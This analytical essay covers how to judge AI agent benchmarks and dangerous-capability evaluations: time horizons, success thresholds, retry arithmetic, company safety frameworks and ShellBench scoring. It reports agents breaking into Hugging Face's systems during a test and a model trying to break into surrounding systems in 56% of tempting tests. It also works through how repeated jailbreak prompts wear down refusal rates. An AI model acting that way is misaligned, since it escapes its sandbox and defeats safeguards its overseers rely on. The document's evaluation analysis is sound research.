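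The averages don't show the large differences between kinds of work. The table combines OpenAI's figures with two from a Russian news article, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

| Task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
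| Writing the software that runs finished models | 25% |

Even the best of these rates is just below an 80% threshold. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that work can look finished but contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

OpenAI's figures come from ordinary use, so its researchers chose which tasks to give the agents. The company warns that these choices may have changed as the models improved. If researchers learned to avoid tasks that agents do badly, the success rate would rise even if the agents hadn't improved. If researchers began assigning harder tasks, the rate would understate the agents' progress.

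### Naam's 16 minutes

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Ramez Naam converted data from OpenAI and Google DeepMind into 80% time horizons. He estimates about 16 minutes for OpenAI's agents, after an adjustment, and about nine minutes for Google's. Google DeepMind published a chart like OpenAI's when it released Gemini 4 Argon, but the chart covered only one period.

Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards because researchers sometimes give agents ambiguous or impossible tasks and the agents' tools sometimes break. This is reasonable for measuring the agent's skill, since even a perfect agent would fail those tasks. But someone who leaves an agent to work alone will also give it unclear instructions and faulty tools, so the unadjusted rate is closer to the rate that matters for an autonomy claim.

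Adjusting for impossible tasks can substantially raise the estimated horizon, as a rough calculation shows. Drawing METR's logistic curve through OpenAI's success rates of 46% and 35%, placed at the logarithmic midpoints of their time ranges (2.8 and 5.7 hours), gives an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes with no adjustment. Dividing both success rates by 0.9 raises the horizon to 26 minutes if 10% of the tasks were impossible, and the same correction raises it to 44 minutes if 20% were. Naam's adjusted figure is also 16 minutes, but the match is a coincidence because his figure was lower before the adjustment.

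Naam says that projections from benchmarks overstate OpenAI's real horizon by a factor of 33, which implies a projected horizon of nearly nine hours. Even 44 minutes is less than a tenth of that. But the nine-hour figure is extrapolated from Epoch AI's index of general capability, using a rule that the time horizon doubles with every five points. The longest horizon on METR's chart, as Naam describes it, was only four hours at an 80% success rate, for Claude Mythos Preview.

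Part of the gap may also come from how people measure task length. METR times skilled people who are often new to the project, and Naam notes that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimates reflect its own experts' pace, a factor of 33 could shrink to about three.

Interventions also complicate the comparison, because when a researcher steps in after ten minutes, nobody learns whether the agent would have recovered by itself. Counting every such session as a failure makes the estimated time horizon too short, while excluding them all would probably make it too long.

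Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted. The period is short, and a change in what researchers delegated could have distorted the trend. He has much stronger evidence that a benchmark horizon of several hours doesn't mean people can leave an agent alone with several hours of real work.

### When a lower success rate is enough

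An agent that fails half the time can still save a lot of work if its failures are easy to spot and undo. The Princeton team argues that 90% success with unpredictable failures is unacceptable for an agent working without human review, which is too strict as a general rule.

Suppose a job takes a person w minutes by hand. She gives it to an agent instead and spends v minutes checking the result. If it is wrong, she spends u minutes undoing it and then does the job herself. Ignoring the agent's own cost, delegating saves her time when

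p > (v + u) / (w + u)

where p is the agent's success rate. For a three-hour job with ten minutes of checking and 20 minutes to undo a failure, the threshold is only 15%. At OpenAI's 46%, she would save about an hour per job on average. If checking took an hour and a half, the threshold would be 55% and she would be better off doing the work herself.

OpenAI's researchers clearly find agents worth using at these success rates. When OpenAI asked what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. The trades were hypothetical, but the researchers had daily experience of the agents' failures. Agents that sometimes fail are particularly well suited to technical questions, because a researcher can try the suggested fix and see whether it works. OpenAI reports that attendance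 at several teams' office hours for technical help fell in 2026, and that one team stopped holding them.

All of this supports a narrower claim than full autonomy: that the agent can work unattended until someone checks the result. The check has to take much less time than the job and happen before anyone relies on the result. Until then, the agent must not be able to do anything the checker can't undo.

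Rewriting old software can meet these conditions, because the old program provides the right answers. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software but can't judge if the science is right* describes a project that used agents to rebuild STAR, a program that matches fragments of genetic code to their place in a genome. When the team ran both versions on 10,000 yeast fragments, the results agreed in more than 99.8% of cases. The comparison couldn't reveal errors that both versions shared. Across eight such projects, agents couldn't reliably judge whether their work was scientifically correct, and much of the human effort moved from writing code to checking it.

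Someone must also have time to check the work. By October, OpenAI's agents were doing 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher per day, or about 46 hours. If each job took an agent one hour to do and a researcher ten minutes to check, each researcher would spend more than seven and a half hours a day checking.

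## Why risk claims need a lower threshold than deployment claims

An AI agent can be dangerous at a success rate far too low for office work. A manager who leaves an agent to work alone needs nearly every attempt to succeed, but someone using the same agent to break into a computer network may need only one success and may be able to keep trying.

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

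1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an AI system has a 30% chance of success per attempt, nine attempts give it a 96% chance of succeeding at least once. Reaching a 95% chance takes 59 attempts at a 5% success rate and 299 at 1%. At $100 per attempt, a 5% success rate means an average cost of $2,000 per break-in, which many criminals could afford.

Attempts on the same target may not be independent. If an agent can always break into 5% of networks and never into the rest, an attacker gains nothing by retrying a network that the agent can't break into. But an attacker who will accept any network can try 59 different ones and have a 95% chance of breaking into at least one. Assuming independence is therefore more likely to give a wrong estimate for an attack on one chosen victim than for indiscriminate crime.

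The same arithmetic applies to safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's tests of cyber "jailbreaks" (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every new prompt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, an attacker would need 34 prompts for a 95% chance that at least one worked, compared with six for Sol. In practice, some prompts may never work however often the attacker repeats them, and OpenAI also monitors users and restricts suspicious accounts. But a 91.5% refusal rate would give little protection on its own against someone who could keep trying.

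### Ruling out a danger

A tester can conclude that a system is ready for deployment only if the lower end of the interval for its success rate is above the threshold, and can rule out a danger only if the upper end is below it. An undecided result supports neither conclusion, so in both cases the burden of proof is on whoever wants to go ahead.

After n failures and no successes, the highest success rate that the results still allow at 95% confidence is

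1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Failures in a row | Highest rate still possible | Chance of a success in 20 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | Over 99% |
| 59 | 5% | 64% |
| 299 | 1% | 18% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 2% |

A system can fail ten times in a row and still be almost certain to succeed at least once for an attacker who tries 20 times.

The number of tries also suggests where to put the threshold. If attackers will make k attempts between them, and society can accept a probability q that at least one succeeds, the success rate has to stay below

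1 − (1 − q)^(1/k)

If attackers make 100 attempts, a 10% chance of at least one success corresponds to a threshold of about 0.1% per attempt. Demonstrating that a system is below this threshold takes about 2,840 failures in a row, or 28 times as many attempts as the attackers would make. That ratio depends on the 10% chance and not on the number of attempts, so it stays at 28 even if the attackers make 10,000 attempts. Testing whole attacks this many times quickly becomes too expensive. A tester may do better with a cheap test of a step that every such attack requires, because she can run it thousands of times.

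The upper bound also applies only to the set-up she tested. An attacker might have better software or a larger budget, so testers of dangerous capabilities work hard to get the best performance they can out of a model, which is called elicitation. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has warned that the usual limits on steps, tokens, time and money may now lead evaluators to underestimate what models can do in cybersecurity. Until recently, a larger budget rarely changed the results, because models tended to get stuck. A model that fails 299 times on a small budget may succeed on a larger one, and the confidence interval doesn't account for that possibility.

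### What the companies' frameworks require

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each publish a framework that describes dangerous levels of capability and the precautions for each level. They define these levels in words, without giving a success rate or a number of attempts.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model can reach Critical, the higher of two levels, in cybersecurity in two ways. It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in "many" well-protected critical systems without human intervention, or it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. Read literally, this might include a model that succeeded once in 50 attempts, but OpenAI doesn't settle the question.

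OpenAI sets numerical "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests in advance, but the framework doesn't list them. A committee of company leaders weighs the scores along with other evidence. OpenAI is more specific about elicitation. It aims to test models at their highest settings, with the best available software around them and in a version that almost never refuses. It still treats any one round of testing as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model can do, so repeated failures alone can't show that a model lacks a capability.

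Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, adds a safety margin through "alert thresholds", which are meant to warn the company that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. Google also wants its tests to be conservative, because outsiders may work much harder than its own testers to draw out a dangerous capability. It makes an exception for AI research, where it doesn't expect anyone to try much harder than Google itself. A model reaches one of the framework's lower levels if, without further safeguards, Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control".

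Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) acknowledges that the company can't yet specify in much detail which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold. It recommends instead that developers make "a strong argument" that their models won't make catastrophic harm significantly more likely. This puts the burden of proof on the developer. However, the recommendations are for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow them if its competitors don't.

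The numbers in the definitions mostly concern cost and speed. For example, Anthropic's threshold for automated research is met if its models could replace all its research staff at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that probably include automation. Leaving out success rates is defensible, since the dangerous rate depends on how many attempts an attacker can make. But the companies could publish the number of attempts they assume, because without it outsiders can't tell whether a 1% success rate would count as dangerous.

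### Acting before proof

OpenAI acted on incomplete evidence in August 2026. On August 7, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level of cyber capability. It had come to that conclusion the night before, after several days of test results and expert assessments. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent.

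Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a two-week pause in one kind of training for its latest models. The company's largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold. Astra was only part of the reason, because OpenAI's agents had also broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test in July. Monitoring, one of the new precautions, added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered.

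Under OpenAI's framework, the company should start work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold, even before a formal decision. The stricter rule, to halt development until the company has specified suitable safeguards, applies only at the Critical level. The "cannot rule out" finding therefore led to a partial pause rather than a full halt.

On September 1, after more testing, OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. Astra had scored perfectly on a test of exploiting known flaws, but it might have seen some of them in training, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 newer flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two unreported flaws. In sessions led by experts, it also produced working attacks on a well-protected browser and a well-protected operating system.

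OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the number of attempts these attacks took. That number matters little for showing that Astra can do something, since one verified attack on a browser shows that it can attack that browser, but it is essential for showing that a model won't do something. In the same announcement, OpenAI reports that Sol tried to break into surrounding systems in 56% of tests designed to tempt it, while Astra never did. Astra's true rate could still be as high as 6% if there were 50 such tests, or 0.3% if there were 1,000.

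Acting early looks right in hindsight, but it could have been right even if Astra had turned out to be harmless. Suppose precautions cost $100 million and would prevent a loss of $100 billion. They are worth taking if the chance of that loss without them is above 0.1%. A loss that large is a reasonable assumption here, since OpenAI's framework covers harms that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

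Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that OpenAI was already planning as though each new model could reach the High level. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that models now need a safety review before moving from research to internal use, and another before release. The company has also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

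### Why the AI Security Institute uses two standards

The AI Security Institute tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks built for practising attacks. One range, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network. A full attack on it takes 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a later version finished it in 6 of 10.

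Succeeding in 3 out of 10 attempts is a clear failure by deployment standards, but it is serious evidence of risk. At a true rate of 30%, nine attempts would probably be enough for an attacker to succeed at least once. Even at 7%, the bottom of the 95% interval, an attacker would need only about 44 attempts for a 95% chance of success. Ten attempts are too few to be sure that the later version was better, but the first result was already a clear warning.

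The AI Security Institute also tracks how fast models are improving, using an 80% success rate. It puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's 80% time horizon at 16 minutes, though only for cyber tasks similar to the institute's own. In February 2026 it estimated that the best models' 80% time horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. Its previous estimate, from November 2025, was a doubling time of eight months at both 50% and 80%, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

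The two standards serve different purposes. A few successes on a cyber range are informative because they show that a model can complete a long attack at all. Tracking a trend requires a measure that the institute can apply to many models in the same way, and reliable success on a short task is probably easier to compare than a rare success on one large network.

Treating a model's 80% time horizon as the limit of what it can do would be badly misleading. If success fell with task length as steeply as in METR's data for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model with an 80% time horizon of 16 minutes would have a 5% time horizon of about 19 hours, nearly the length of The Last Ones. This is only an illustration, because METR used different tasks.

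Token budgets also differ, with models getting 2.5 million per task in the trend series and up to 100 million on the ranges. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports that without the lower cap, success rates were too high for the institute to calculate time horizons, partly because its longest task takes a person only 12 hours.

### Estimating rare successes

Counting successes works poorly when they are rare. A system that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts has a 90% chance of failing 100 times in a row. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried two shortcuts for estimating low success rates.

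In the milestone method, the tester splits a task into stages, starts the agent at each stage with the earlier ones already done, and multiplies the success rates. If an agent passes each of four stages 20% of the time, its estimated success rate is 0.16%, and a few dozen attempts at each stage are enough for a rough figure. In the expert best-of-N method, the agent suggests N possible next actions and an expert picks the best. Each choice counts as a one-in-N chance, so if the expert chooses from ten suggestions three times, the estimated success rate is one in 1,000.

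Højmark and colleagues tested both methods in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (2024). Both gave steadier estimates than simple counting, but biased ones. The milestone method underestimated the agent's success rate on many tasks because it assumes that the agent will follow a fixed route. Expert best-of-N underestimated it on every task, and by more. If five of the ten suggestions would have worked at each of the three steps, the agent's true chance of success was 12.5%, more than 100 times the estimate. In a risk assessment, underestimating the success rate is more dangerous than overestimating it.

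In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones and colleagues measured how likely each of a set of prompts was to produce a harmful response. The highest of these probabilities rose predictably as they tried more prompts, which let them forecast behaviour over up to 1,000 times as many prompts as they had tested. The method is better suited to a chatbot that answers millions of people than to an attack with dozens of steps.

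For long attacks, partial progress can give early warning that a model is getting close to finishing, before it has done so even once. On The Last Ones, a 32-step attack, Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, and Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, completed 16. These averages can't be converted into a success rate, because a model may get stuck at the same step every time.

### Detection, lucky runs and false alarms

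One objection to the retry arithmetic is that failed attacks can get an attacker caught. Briefly's *Future OpenAI models likely to pose "high" cybersecurity risk, it says*, a summary of the Axios story, includes the remark that "in any defended environment this would be caught pretty easily". The AI Security Institute's ranges had no active defenders, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms.

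Suppose each failed attempt has a probability d of getting the attacker shut out for good. If he otherwise keeps going, his chance of eventually succeeding is

p / (p + (1 − p) × d)

| Chance that a failure ends the attack | 5% success per attempt | 30% success per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 34% | 81% |
| 50% | 10% | 46% |
| 100% | 5% | 30% |

Good detection makes a big difference, especially against a weak attacker, but only where defenders can see the failures. An attacker looking for a browser flaw can practise on their own copy, so the victim sees only the finished attack. Many organisations also have weak defences, and an attacker who is shut out of one can move to the next. The best solution is to test with defenders present, which the institute says it plans to do.

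A single success may be a fluke, or depend on test conditions that wouldn't hold in real life. The AI Security Institute, for example, says it can't be sure that Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. A single success is still a good reason to repeat the test, check the record for shortcuts and try a harder target. If the success is genuine, it disproves the claim that the model can't do the task under the conditions tested.

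Failures can also mislead. Mythos Preview didn't finish the institute's second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an industrial site. It got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so the institute warned that the result did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment. About a month later, the newer version finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts.

The most practical objection to a very low threshold is that it would flag every model, because no number of failures can show that a success rate is zero. A warning issued for every model would soon become uninformative. In their frameworks, the companies partly avoid this problem by asking how much a model adds to what people could already do. OpenAI compares the help a model gives novices in making biological or chemical weapons with the tools available in 2021, and Google compares misuse with a world without generative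 AI. If attackers using ordinary tools already succeed 5% of the time, a model that also succeeds 5% of the time may add little, unless it makes each attempt much cheaper.

A flag can also lead to steps short of a ban, starting with more testing, then tighter security, and then limits on who may use the model. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that in November OpenAI gave a small group of vetted customers access to a model rated Critical. OpenAI said the model had helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in Linux, 588 of them previously unknown. The company also said it had sent 304 critical findings, with proposed fixes, to Linux's maintainers.

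## One set of results judged by different standards

People who agree on a system's scores can still disagree about whether it passed. The published results of ShellBench, a benchmark of everyday computer work released in November 2026, are detailed enough to be judged by several standards.

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 100 tasks based on more than 10 million user requests. It used five harnesses (Claude Code, Codex, OpenClaw, Hermes and Pi) and three effort levels, with three attempts at each task. One model didn't run in Hermes, which left 59 combinations of model and harness and 53,100 runs (59 × 100 × 3 × 3). Koc is chief architect of the OpenClaw Foundation, so he has an interest in how OpenClaw performs.

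### All-or-nothing marking

*Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks* (Koc, 2026) reports that the median request is 43 words long and comes with 188 files. Most tasks contain a complication, such as an outdated record or a suspicious email. Code tests grade ten of the tasks. For the other 90, a language model checks the work against about eight criteria per task, and an attempt passes only if it meets all of them.

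In one task, the agent has to choose a restaurant for four friends that evening. An old web page lists one restaurant as open, but a newer email says it is closed for a private party. A second restaurant can't promise food without shellfish, to which one of the friends is allergic. Of 531 attempts, 522 picked the right restaurant, but only 152 (29%) passed. Another 331 met every criterion except one, which required the note to name the files behind the decision on budget and timing.

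Without that criterion, 483 attempts (91%) would have passed. The criterion is defensible because the request asked for "the exact files", but the marking scheme required five particular records by name. Most of the failed notes would have satisfied someone who only wanted dinner.

The same choice affects the whole benchmark. GPT-6 Astra passed 62.5% of attempts, averaged over the five harnesses. Its score rose to 70.5% when Koc and colleagues rescored the submissions without the criteria on naming sources, and to 74.7% when they also dropped the criteria on outdated information. Astra therefore misses a 70% threshold under the full marking scheme but meets it under either of the looser ones.

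To pass, an attempt must also meet safety criteria, such as not revealing private messages and not recommending a duplicate payment. Astra failed at least one safety criterion in 6.5% of the attempts that were otherwise correct, so its success rate on correctness alone would be about 67%. Some of these failures are really omissions. In another task, for example, a plan fails a safety criterion if it never mentions a child's school pickup.

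### One attempt or three

Astra solved 75.1% of tasks at least once in three attempts (pass@3) and 48.8% all three times (pass^3). If it had the same 62.5% chance on every task, those figures would be 94.7% and 24.4%. The published figures are enough to work out how often it succeeded once or twice:

| Successes in three attempts | Astra's results | Same 62.5% chance on every task |
|---|---|---|
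| 3 | 48.8% | 24.4% |
| 2 | 14.8% | 43.9% |
| 1 | 11.5% | 26.4% |
| 0 | 24.9% | 5.3% |

Astra got the same result all three times on about 74% of tasks. If every task had been equally hard for it, that figure would have been 30%. It seems to succeed consistently on many tasks and fail consistently on many others, so retrying a failed task helps less than you would expect from its average success rate.

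An older benchmark of Mac tasks shows the same pattern. Help Net Security's *macOS is becoming a proving ground for AI agents* (2026) reports that the best set-up solved 85.2% of those tasks at least once in four attempts and 58.6% in all four.

Suppose the claim is that Astra "completes everyday computer tasks". The table gives the verdict at four thresholds.

| Threshold | Single attempt (62.5%) | At least one of three (75.1%) | All three (48.8%) |
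|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| 60% | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| 70% | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| 80% | Fail | Fail | Fail |

These verdicts apply to the 100 tasks in the benchmark. For everyday tasks in general, the 95% intervals could be as wide as 54% to 71% for a single attempt, 67% to 84% for at least one success and 39% to 59% for all three successes. With intervals that wide, five of the twelve verdicts would be undecided because the interval includes the threshold. These are the verdicts at 60% and 70% for a single attempt, 70% and 80% for at least one success, and 50% for all three.

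The judge also adds some uncertainty. GPT-6.1 Sol was both the judge and one of the models tested, so it marked its own work. Human annotators agreed with it on 89.9% of a sample of decisions about single criteria, but nobody independently marked whole submissions. When the judge marked 40 unchanged submissions repeatedly, six received both a pass and a fail. An inconsistent judge can make an agent look less consistent than it is, so Astra's true pass^3 may be somewhat higher than 48.8%.

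### The harness changes the verdict

Astra's average also hides a difference of almost ten percentage points between harnesses:

| Harness | Single attempt | All three attempts | Average cost per attempt | Single attempt at a 60% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pi | 65.3% | 52.7% | $0.60 | Pass |
| Hermes | 64.7% | 51.3% | $0.86 | Pass |
| Codex | 64.7% | 54.7% | $0.83 | Pass |
| OpenClaw | 62.4% | 47.7% | $1.94 | Pass |
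| Claude Code | 55.4% | 37.7% | $1.27 | Fail |

Someone who tested Astra only in Claude Code would conclude that it falls short of 60%. A 50% threshold on all three attempts splits the harnesses differently. Astra meets it in Pi, Hermes and Codex but not in OpenClaw or Claude Code. OpenAI's three models made well over twice as many tool calls in Claude Code as they averaged across harnesses, but none of them did better there than in Codex.

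Koc and colleagues conclude that the harness had little effect, which is true across the full range of models. The 11 models that ran in every harness averaged between 42.9% and 45.2% in each one. Differences between models accounted for 95.7% of the variation in scores, and differences between harnesses for 0.4%. But the models ranged from very weak to very strong, which makes any other source of variation look small. Among the five best models, the harness accounted for 16.5% of the variation. When a score is close to the threshold, a difference of a few points is enough to change the verdict.

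The effect was much larger on the Mac tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 39.2% of them with only screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard, but 73.7% in OpenClaw. Most of OpenClaw's advantage came from ready-made instructions for common chores, and the advantage disappeared on tasks those instructions didn't cover.

Whether a model meets a threshold can also depend on its reasoning effort setting. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 60.4% at its lowest setting and 56.3% at its highest, so it met a 60% threshold at the lowest setting but not at the highest. Most models improved with more effort. Claude Sonnet 5.5, for example, rose from 29.8% to 48.9%.

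### What a success costs

Three models scored above 60% on average, and their prices differ far more than their success rates do.

| Model | Success rate | Cost per attempt | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.5% | $1.10 | $1.76 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 61.9% | $0.83 | $1.34 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 61.4% | $0.19 | $0.31 |

The last column is an average across the benchmark, not the price of solving any particular task.

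All three models meet a 60% threshold if price doesn't matter. A limit of $1 per attempt rules out Astra, and a limit of 50 cents rules out Fable as well. But these success rates and prices are averages over the harnesses. In Pi, Astra costs only 60 cents per attempt and has a higher success rate than its average, so it would qualify under the $1 limit. Anyone setting a price limit therefore needs to specify which harness it applies to.

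Astra costs about $91 more than Sol per 100 attempts and completes about one more task. On those figures, Astra is worth the extra money only if the difference between a success and a failure is worth more than about $83. The 1.1-point difference in success rates could easily be due to the choice of tasks, so this calculation may overstate Astra's value.

If the user can recognise a correct result, retrying with Sol may be better value than a single attempt with Astra. Three attempts with Sol cost about 57 cents, roughly half the price of one with Astra. Koc and colleagues don't give Sol's pass@3, but it must be at least 69%, given Sol's pass@1 of 61.4% and pass^3 of 45.8%.

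Koc and colleagues estimated all these costs from list prices and the number of tokens each model used, and they left out the cost of marking. They publish averages, so some attempts may have cost much more. An enforced cost limit would have stopped those attempts early and might have lowered the success rate.

### Two complete criteria

The phrase "completes everyday computer tasks" is too vague to settle an argument. The table replaces it with two criteria, one for a capability claim and one for an autonomy claim. The numbers are examples, and a tester with different tasks or more serious failures should change them.

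| Choice | Capability claim | Autonomy claim |
|---|---|---|
| Success criterion | The result meets every correctness and safety criterion for the task | The same, with no human help after the request |
| Threshold | 60% of tasks | 90% of accepted tasks, or the human success rate if that is higher |
| Attempts | Three, of which at least one must succeed; the developer names a check that can find it | Three, all of which must succeed |
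| Budget | $3 and 30 minutes per task, for all three attempts | $1 and 10 minutes per attempt |
| Harness | Pi, in the version used for ShellBench, at high effort | The same, with no permission to send messages, make payments or delete files |
| Human reference | Average success rate of office workers with the same files, published beside the system's score | The same average, which the system must at least match |
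| Sample | 200 unpublished tasks | 400 unpublished tasks |
| Confidence | The whole 95% interval lies above the threshold | The same |
| Coverage | 100%; a declined task counts as a failure | At least 80%; a declined task doesn't count as a failure if the agent stops before doing harm |

With 200 tasks, a system whose true rate is 70% has about an 80% chance of meeting the capability criterion.

### Applying them to Astra

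ShellBench does not report pass@3 for Astra in Pi alone, but the other two figures imply an average of at least 71.6% across the three effort levels. With 100 tasks, the lower end of the 95% interval would be about 62%, just above the threshold. Astra did slightly better at high effort than on average, and three attempts cost about $1.80. Astra therefore probably meets the capability threshold.

That verdict assumes the developer's check can find the successful attempt, which ShellBench didn't test. If a user picked a correct result in only 80% of the cases where there was one, the 71.6% would fall to 57%. ShellBench also has only half as many tasks as the criterion requires, and about a fifth of its runs were on tasks its makers plan to publish.

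Astra clearly fails the autonomy criterion. It succeeded on all three attempts at only 52.7% of tasks in Pi. Koc and colleagues don't report how well the models can decline tasks they would fail, but that data couldn't change the result for Astra. Even if Astra accepted every task it would solve on all three attempts, it would have to accept others to reach 80% coverage, so its success rate on accepted tasks would be at most 66% (52.7 / 80). To reach a 90% success rate, it would have to decline at least 41% of the tasks.

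The missing human success rate matters more because it would help show whether the criterion is fair. Many people would choose the right restaurant but forget to name all five files. If office workers met every criterion on only 60% of tasks, the 90% threshold would require the agent to do much better than the people it might replace.

Koc and colleagues suggest that independent reviewers mark whole submissions and record what they had to check or correct before using each one. Those records would help show how well a person can pick out a correct result, which the capability criterion depends on. If the reviewers also marked office workers' submissions without knowing who had done the work, the same study could provide the human success rate.
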